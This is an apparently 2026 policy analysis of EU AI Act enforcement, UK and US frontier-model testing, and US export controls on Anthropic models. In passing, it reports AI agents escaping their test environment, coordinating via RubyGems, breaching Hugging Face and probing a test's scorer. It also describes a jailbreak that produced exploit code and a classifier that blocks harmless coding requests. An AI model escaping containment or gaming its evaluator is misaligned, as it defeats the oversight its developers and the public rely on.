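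On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, two American AI safety non-profits, published their own reports on the hack. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. No public authority had disclosed nearly as much by then. But neither group had the legal power to make OpenAI hand over the records, or any power over what it did next.

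In September, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senate committees can subpoena documents and question executives in public, but they can't fine a company or recall its product. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC can compel documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so it isn't really a response to the breach. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several US states were investigating as well.

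The Commission had one advantage over all of them, because the Act obliges OpenAI to report serious incidents to it. Virkkunen confirmed in November that the companies had sent reports. The Commission did very little in public at first. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained in July that Europe's response "has been silence". On 1 September Regnier said only that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and took the matter very seriously. The formal questions about the incidents came in October and November, three to four months after the breach and later than the Senate's inquiry.

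The Commission was slow, but it is the only one of these bodies with rules written for this kind of failure. If it proved a breach of Article 55, it could fine OpenAI and restrict its models in a market of some 450 million people. Neither Hawley nor the FTC has a federal statute on frontier models to enforce, and METR can only publish.

The Commission might not be able to apply the requirements to this failure. The first difficulty is a dispute over whether they cover models that are still in testing. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that there is no clear consensus on this. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a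 failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be the company's poor assessment, not the escape itself.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship, Sol. This may help the Commission, because if Sol was already on sale in Europe in July, OpenAI can't easily describe it as a prototype that the Act doesn't cover yet, even if the agents were running in a test at the time.

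A second difficulty is that the attack happened in mid-July, before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. OpenAI's duties already applied, so it could still have breached them, but EU law doesn't allow retroactive penalties, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely say so. This may be one reason why the November questions focus on what the companies have changed since. The Commission can fine a company for a risk assessment that is still inadequate in November. Such a case would also concern models that Europeans are using, which would avoid much of the argument about testing.

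Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, told Soares that market restriction is one of the Act's strongest tools, but that a provider can respond by saying it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. He would rather have the Commission check whether companies are keeping their promises in the Code and specify what it could demand of them, such as cutting a model's internet access until the safety problems are fixed. That seems right for incidents like this one, because a company has usually moved on to its next model by the time a regulator finishes investigating.

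Incident reporting has also been patchy. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an episode in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), agents are believed to have used RubyGems to communicate before the Hugging Face break-in. A report in May might have given the AI Office several weeks' warning, although it's far from clear that the office would have known what to do with it. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies don't always know what their agents are doing. A reporting duty can't help when a company hasn't noticed an incident.

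### Who would do the testing

Estimates of the AI Office's size range from 125 to 145 people, depending on the source and date, but the number who can evaluate a frontier model matters more for enforcement. Stan puts the evaluation unit at 36. A Commission official told Soares that 38 people work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figures of 36, 38 and more than 40 probably all describe the same team.

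About 10 companies got the safety questions. If everyone in the safety unit did nothing but supervise those companies, there would be about four people for each. Those four would have to read the company's Framework and Model Reports, follow up its incidents and, if necessary, run an Article 92 evaluation of a model that hundreds of the developer's staff may be working on. They would then have to repeat this work for the next release. That looks like too few people, even if the staff are excellent.

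The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement work, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, the two teams would have 110 people in total. Pour Demain, one of the non-profits behind the November open letter, thinks supervising general-purpose models will require at least 160 people by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Benifei and Pandit are both concerned about staffing, and Benifei also wants the office to have stronger political backing.

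The AI Office does have outside help. It can draw on the Scientific Panel, which has 60 members and is chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Mätzler reports that it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, assists too. But the Office still needs full-time engineers, because the panel's academics and specialists have other jobs and won't spend three weeks running a test, though they can judge whether it was well designed.

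The AI Office now has easier ways to learn about problems, including a tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints. Article 89(2) gives companies that build on another company's model the right to complain about its provider, for example if the provider withholds technical documentation or neglects systemic risks. A hospital software firm whose supplier won't explain why a model has started behaving oddly may be a better source of information than a formal request, because the firm works with the model every day and has a commercial reason to speak up.

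Equipment is a further constraint, because models that can hack have to be tested in an environment they can't escape, as OpenAI found out in July. The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, etailment reports. In a press release, the Commission says that ENISA and the Commission's research centre will create a platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, and promises new capacity for evaluating models in support of the AI Office. UK AISI already tests such models by agreement with their makers, whereas companies can't refuse testing by the Commission.

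### Whether to talk first

The Commission has defended its caution openly. Its AI Act help pages describe "technical compliance dialogues" as a preferred first tool for checking compliance and answering providers' questions. It has held these talks since 2025 and said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". There is a decent case for this. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, which is new, and a company still working out what a good risk assessment looks like will probably tell a regulator more on a call than in a letter drafted by lawyers worried about a 3% fine. Talks also require fewer staff. Mätzler, who saw the process from the companies' side, calls the approach before August very cooperative.

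In the August letters, the AI Office made no safety request to some companies that had talked to it, and it sent the copyright requests to companies that hadn't. This gives companies a good reason to talk. But the fines for misleading answers seem to apply to formal requests, so a developer that keeps up a friendly dialogue may face less risk for a vague or incomplete answer than one that gets a letter. The AI Office found the documents from its dialogue with OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient.

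In a July letter, researchers and civil society groups asked the Commission to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, which it has largely done. By her estimate that period ends in early February, so proceedings opened in December or January would fall just inside it. Uuk calls the Commission's requests a necessary first step that isn't enough to enforce the Act.

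The November open letter, as Uuk summarises it, makes a stronger argument. The signatories want the Commission to go through the whole sequence, from evaluations to market removal and fines, and to develop the capacity to verify companies' claims, for instance about how much computing they used or what their evaluations showed. They want this because the most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations, as they did in Larkfield's case. A request for information only gets the AI Office more declarations from the same company, though with a penalty for lying. An evaluation under Article 92 is the first step at which the AI Office learns something about the model that the developer hasn't told it. The first compulsory evaluation will therefore probably be better evidence of whether the Act works than the first fine.

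Some critics come from the opposite side. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), the American law firm King & Spalding accused the EU of "legislating by hypothesis", meaning that it had imposed binding duties without knowing their costs or whether companies could meet them. The firm quoted the Commission's own research centre, which had conceded that only implementation can answer such questions. The article dates from April, before the powers over models applied, and criticises the Act in general. Its best evidence is that the high-risk rules were running late, whereas the model rules started on time. But its main point does apply to the model rules, since no one has yet seen an Article 92 evaluation or knows whether a company would obey an Article 93 order. Using the rules is the obvious way to find out whether they work, though the firm was writing for companies outside the EU and presumably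 wasn't hoping for more enforcement.

The Commission may hesitate for reasons unrelated to evidence. An EU official told AFP, in a report published by The New Indian Express, that the bloc might be reluctant to use its full powers against American firms because of Europe's dependence on their technology and Washington's reaction to earlier fines. The Google fine in July shows that the Commission will sometimes go ahead anyway. But losing access to a leading AI model would harm Europeans more than getting slightly different search results.

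If proceedings do open, the easiest case may concern a company's answers to the November questions rather than the Hugging Face attack. The Commission would only have to show that an answer was incomplete or misleading, although the company might still object that the Act gave the Commission no right to ask. To punish the attack itself, the Commission would have to win the arguments about testing and about the date.

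## Who tests the most capable models before release?

The Commission can order an evaluation of a model but hasn't announced one. Two other government bodies, UK AISI in London and CAISI in Washington, regularly test frontier models, often before release, but only if developers give them access. In September 2026 Anthropic didn't let UK AISI test its newest Mythos model.

### What a tester gets

CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with the centre since 2024, and a spokesperson said those partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

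Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before release, keep testing it afterward, and do other research with the developer. Developers frequently supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testers need these because when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they can't measure what it could do if someone got past its refusals. Staff from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

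Developers don't have to act on the results. The agreements support what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", and the announcement mentions no power to delay or block a release. The listed aims include understanding international AI competition, which is not normally a safety regulator's reason for testing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is in much the same position. It is a directorate of the British science department, according to its website. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that making companies share their models would take legislation.

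Suppose Larkfield, the invented Californian company, has agreements with both bodies. In early August 2027 it gives each of them two versions of its model Tern, the one customers will get and one without refusals. Two weeks later the British testers tell Larkfield that the second version can break into a simulated hospital network, and that they got the ordinary version to do the same within an hour. Larkfield's engineers strengthen the refusals. They can't do much about the underlying ability, which is part of what makes Tern good at writing software, so the company accepts it. Tern goes on sale on 20 September as planned. The testers helped improve the product but had no say in its release, and the AI Office learns what they found from Larkfield's Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

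In June President Trump signed an executive order that promised a voluntary process for sharing models with the government 30 days before a wider release, and ruled out turning it into a licensing regime. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said later that month that no such process existed yet, although the White House was already asking the company to stagger its next release. OpenAI complied, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration had no licensing power over OpenAI, but it had just used export controls to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, which must have made its request harder to refuse.

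The White House finalised its testing framework in early August. The framework covers models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) and applies only to closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*). The administration hadn't published the text when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check what the developers had agreed to.

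According to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, has no permanent head and has a new name that includes the words "Super Intelligence", and its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. HeadTopics is an aggregator, so the details may be slightly off.

### Mythos, day by day

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the best-documented case of which governments got to test a dangerous model, and when. Anthropic thought the model was so good at finding security flaws that it decided not to release it publicly. The days below are counted from the announcement.

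- 7 April, day 0. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited it to 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.
- 13 April, day 6. UK AISI published its test results. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network, as Farrell (2026) recounts in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*. The institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.
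- 15 April, day 8. The British government sent business leaders an open letter about the risk and how to respond.
- The same week. POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it hadn't been able to test the model.
- May, between days 24 and 54. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.
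- Late May, about day 50. Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Months of wrangling over the type and scope of that access followed, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), and the American restrictions in June complicated the talks further.
- 2 August, day 117. The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began.
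- 1 September, day 147. Anthropic launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, for approved partners.
- 10 September, day 156. The Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, which approved partners had been using since June, and said that the agency wouldn't get Mythos 5.1.

The British figure of six days runs to published results, while the European figure of 156 days runs only to confirmation that testing was under way, which understates the gap. However, ENISA was testing a later version than the one UK AISI examined in April, and it got that version roughly three months after the first outside users did. ENISA may also have had access for a few days before the Commission confirmed it.

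About 50 days passed before Anthropic made an offer, and more than 100 between the offer and the confirmed test. The Decoder blames Europe's weakness for the lack of access in April. Because Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, it attributes the problem to Europe's lack of a counterpart at UK AISI's technical level rather than to unwillingness to cooperate. That is plausible as a partial explanation, but OpenAI offered access unprompted while dealing with the same European bodies and the same government in Washington. ENISA had also received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, by the time it was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI started releasing Astra on 3 September, so the agency had it within about a week.

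The comparison is limited because OpenAI intended to sell Astra widely, so giving it to a European agency was a smaller concession than handing over a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public. The May offer of a specialised hacking model is better evidence, although it doesn't show that any testing took place. The Commission may have been slow too. When a Bloomberg journalist asked in May whether it had requested access to Mythos, its spokesman Regnier didn't give a direct answer.

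How much a five-month delay matters depends on how quickly other developers catch up. UK AISI has found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, now perform about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Nobody has shown that this holds for a model as strong as Mythos. If it does, ENISA began testing around the time attackers could expect to download a similar model.

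ENISA can test those open models without a company's cooperation. Its director, Juhan Lepassaar, has confirmed that it tests Chinese ones on networks cut off from the internet, according to Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı*, but the agency keeps the models' names and its methods secret. ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reported in October that ENISA is also testing how well the French company Mistral's models find, fix and exploit security holes. So Europe's problem with access concerns the strongest closed models, nearly all of them American.

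ENISA is separate from the AI Office and is mainly interested in what a model like Mythos can do to European computer systems. In May Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as possible recipients of OpenAI's model, and in September he confirmed only that ENISA had Mythos. ENISA's findings could help the AI Office decide whether to open a case, but they wouldn't cover the other risks that companies must examine under the Code, such as help with biological weapons.

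### The British lose their place

UK AISI seemed to have a secure head start in the spring but had lost it by September. When Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, Anthropic didn't give it to the institute, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. It gave the institute no explanation, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit.

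On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request apparently covered models that the two companies had launched two days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). British testers could presumably still use those models as ordinary customers, but without early access or the versions with safeguards removed.

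A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That seems to conflict with an earlier British account. The British government had told ITPro that month that UK AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Perhaps the Americans had finished with Astra before the British started. Otherwise, the policy was newer than the official suggested.

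On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced that the institute would have access again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted 40 days for Anthropic's strongest model, and longer if the institute still hasn't received that version.

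Since then, UK AISI has been able to test at least OpenAI's models. On 1 December it published tests in which GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had their safeguards switched off, the network had no human defenders, and a router fault gave the models a better start than the institute had intended. The tests therefore don't show whether such models can beat a well-defended organisation, a question the institute also left open in April.

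OpenAI said the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and that the company had put the model on sale with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It is unclear whether the British results led to those safeguards. The results went to the prime minister before publication, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used them to tell organisations to reassess their risks. By then the model had been on sale for two weeks, and customers in Europe and elsewhere had not been able to read why the safeguards were needed.

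Bloomberg pressed Narayan in October on how long the arrangement with Washington would last. He said that anyone who relied on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

### Pay and contracts

The British government designed UK AISI to compete with AI companies for staff. According to Farrell, the institute offers technical experts double the normal civil service salary by counting the cost as research spending, and it has a fast-track approval procedure for recruitment. It still pays less than the private sector. The AI Office hires its technology specialists on contracts that come up for renewal every year and last six years at most. In autumn 2025 it was struggling to hire at all. The Decoder reports that hiring dragged on for months, until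 candidates took other jobs, and that pay scales left little room to attract people from industry.

By April UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, while the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people. UK AISI had £100 million in public funding, and in October the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The EU's comparable spending includes a €9 million tender for outside evaluators. This kind of money pays for test environments such as the simulated network in December's results. UK AISI built that network with an American security company and expected to use it for months, but the new models beat it at the first attempt. If the AI Office wanted to run its own tests, it would have to replace its test environments as often.

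The EU could copy some of this cheaply. Farrell recommends permanent contracts for the AI Office's specialists and a direct line from them to von der Leyen and Virkkunen. The Office could also use Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI publishes for anyone to use. Evaluators in several countries, including the US, already use it.

Better pay alone wouldn't have given Europe earlier access to Mythos. HeadTopics puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, and its leadership has been in turmoil, yet the White House could ask that US agencies test new models before anyone else. UK AISI, the best-funded body of its kind, had to wait. A large budget and good staff improve the tests and give developers a reason to cooperate, but they don't oblige them to.

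### Power without access?

Many people think the EU has legal power over developers but no access to their models, while Britain has access but no legal power. Farrell comes close to this view in an April article. He argues that Britain has the expertise but relies on companies' goodwill, and that the EU should combine its enforcement powers with British-style resources.

The claim about Britain is right, though its access depends on the goodwill of the White House as well as the companies. UK AISI also gets more from its access than its lack of legal power suggests. The April results led to a government warning within two days, and defenders could start preparing while most European agencies still knew little beyond what Anthropic had announced. If the main purpose of early access is to give hospitals and banks time to protect themselves, Britain has most of what it needs, even though it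 cannot block a release.

The European evidence is weaker. Europe waited 156 days for access to a Mythos model, and the Commission couldn't use any of its enforcement powers for the first 117. ENISA got access within 39 days of the powers starting, but the timing alone is little evidence that the powers led to the access, because talks had been going on since May and Washington had eased its restrictions in the meantime.

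Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the Act, told POLITICO in April that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic hadn't released the model on the market, and that binding obligations would follow if it did. Farrell thinks the Act gives the AI Office some authority over a model from pre-training onwards if the company plans to sell it in the EU. Neither reading helps the EU much with a model that its developer shares with a few dozen partners, mostly American, and doesn't intend to sell in Europe. The more dangerous a company thinks its model is, the less likely it is to put it on general sale, which weakens the EU's legal claim to examine it. The Commission's exception for internal use that affects people in the EU might sometimes close this gap, but no court has tested it.

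Compulsory evaluations would probably also give testers a different kind of access. A developer that shares a model voluntarily may send a version without safeguards and answer the testers' questions the same day. In a compulsory evaluation, it would probably be as guarded as it is when replying to formal letters, and the Commission would usually see the model only after release.

Some proposals would give the EU earlier rights. Farrell wants the next revision of the Act to require authorisation before the most capable models go on sale. Hungary has suggested a milder measure, requiring laboratories to have independent evaluators on site, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, which reported on a meeting of EU digital ministers on 1 December. Authorisation would give the AI Office the power to stop a release in Europe, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI has under its agreements. Evaluators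 inside the labs would see models much sooner. But the leading laboratories are in the US, and the EU's main way to make them admit evaluators is to threaten their European sales. That threat would have had little effect in the case of Mythos in April, when Anthropic wasn't offering it for general sale anywhere.

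## Can Washington decide which models and rules Europe gets?

Washington can decide which American models Europeans get, and in June 2026 it did so for 19 days. It has had far less success in changing European rules. President Trump and his ambassador in Brussels attacked EU regulation of American companies that year, yet the Act's duties for the most capable models survived almost unchanged, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule.

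### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, in the US or abroad, including its own foreign employees.

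The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

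The government's account was much graver. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control agency, told Congress in July that the department had based the order on its own assessment of the risk. He said this work was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if officials thought that even a small leak of Mythos's abilities was unacceptable, although the letter didn't say so.

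Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a supply-chain blacklist. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities. European customers also lost access to the models, although they had no part in the dispute.

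Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5. The next day Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, inform the government of malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones (as quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic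 also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to new models, its own staff to work beside them, and computing power for their tests.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often too, for users everywhere. If Fable 5 now declines a German programmer's routine request, the reason may be a setting that Anthropic adopted to satisfy the Commerce Department. No public account describes the AI Office taking any part in that decision.

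The directive also strengthened the voluntary testing framework that Trump had ordered earlier in June. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company, confidentially and without public consultation, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cites. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence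 uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Commerce applied the order to all foreigners, including Danes, and didn't say which military-intelligence use it had in mind.

The legal dispute is mainly about whether someone who asks a model a question and reads the answer has received an export. The regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the US. But a Fable 5 user never sees the model's parameters, design or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

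The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model through distillation, using only the model's answers. The Harvard essay casts doubt on this argument by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program. Engineers can do that with effort, but the regulations don't count giving a foreigner the finished program as this kind of export.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations cover information necessary to develop controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify if they help someone build tools for a cyberattack. This reasoning supports blocking those answers, but it supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters don't work, which the two sides disputed. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the best case for a total ban, arguing that if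 officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical questions later.

No court has decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. If that bill becomes law, it will settle most of the argument in the government's favour.

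### How a withdrawal under the Act would differ

The Commission couldn't have acted three days after a release, because the AI Office would probably have had to evaluate the model first. Kessler's agency didn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, acting in three days would have been much better than acting in three months.

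The slower route has the advantage that the company learns what it has done wrong. Anthropic had to work out the government's concern from conversations and a report it believed was the basis for the order. The Commission would need findings it could defend, and the provider could challenge them in the EU's courts. Under the EU treaties, though, a challenge doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders it. The Commission isn't especially open with the public either. Much of what is known about its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic comes from news reports and Virkkunen's remarks to journalists.

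In principle an American company can also go to court or apply for a licence. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which restored access to its models in under three weeks, probably faster than a lawsuit would have. In its June statement, the company said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. The Act comes closer to that than the June letter does, though the Commission has not yet publicly used it against a model.

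The Act also does not let the Commission force a company to supply a model, so the Commission could do nothing for European customers on 13 June.

### Fines and tariffs

On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Of that, €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million was for stopping app developers from pointing users to cheaper offers outside its Play store, according to AFP's *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine*.

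The next day, Trump said the penalties would be "entirely reversed", predicted a substantial tariff, and announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets Washington impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair. According to Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*, a new investigation would take months, though Trump could revive a dormant one into European digital taxes. RTVI's *«США не копилка для Европы»* reported that the US trade representative's office didn't answer when Politico asked whether it was planning an investigation. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, warned that the dispute could lead to the use of the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law for retaliating against economic pressure.

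Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, told CNBC in March that Europe would need American AI hardware and data centres, and shouldn't overregulate the companies that provide them or fine them enormous sums (El Periódico's *EEUU reclama a Bruselas no multar a las tecnológicas* (2026)). On 17 November he said in Brussels that Europeans could regulate as they liked in Europe, but that regulating what American companies do in the US was "unacceptable" (Infobae's *EEUU acusa a la UE de regular la actividad de empresas estadounidenses* (2026)).

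His examples in November were the EU's sustainability directives and its proposed space law. He said talks on non-tariff barriers under the 2025 trade agreement, which caps most American tariffs on EU goods at 15%, were behind schedule. He named the EU's carbon border levy and deforestation rules as the main points of friction, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. pide a la UE desregular y admite dudas sobre el futuro* (2026). His demands in August, reported in *EUA pressionam UE a cumprir compromissos de comércio e aliviar restrições* (2026), also concerned the sustainability directives. As far as these reports show, he didn't mention the AI Act on either occasion.

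There is little sign that this pressure changed any EU rule on frontier models. Negotiators agreed on the Digital Omnibus in May, two months before the Google fine and Trump's threat. It delayed rules that burden both European and American companies, but left in place the rules for the most capable models, which fall mostly on American companies. If Washington had been steering the negotiations, one would expect the rules for the most capable models to have been delayed instead. American complaints may have added to a general appetite for simpler rules, but the official reasons for the delay are plausible on their own. The Commission's powers over model providers took effect nine days after Trump's threat, and it sent its first requests before the end of August.

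Individual decisions are harder to judge. The Commission went ahead with an earlier Google fine, of €2.95 billion in September 2025, but El Periódico reported that it nearly postponed the fine because of trade tensions with Washington. The unnamed EU official who told AFP that Brussels might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies gave Washington's reaction to fines as one reason. If he is right, the effect will be in cases the Commission delays or never opens, which outsiders have no good way to count.

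The cases the Commission reportedly plans against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a better test than anything so far. They concern agents that escaped during the companies' own tests, presumably on American servers. Puzder could fairly say that such cases regulate American companies in America, though the Commission would reply that these companies chose to sell in Europe.

American critics of the Act already make a related complaint. Nagrath (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that compliance costs could deter American investment in AI and weaken the country's lead over China. She wants Europe to simplify its rules and cooperate more closely with Washington.

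### Europe's response

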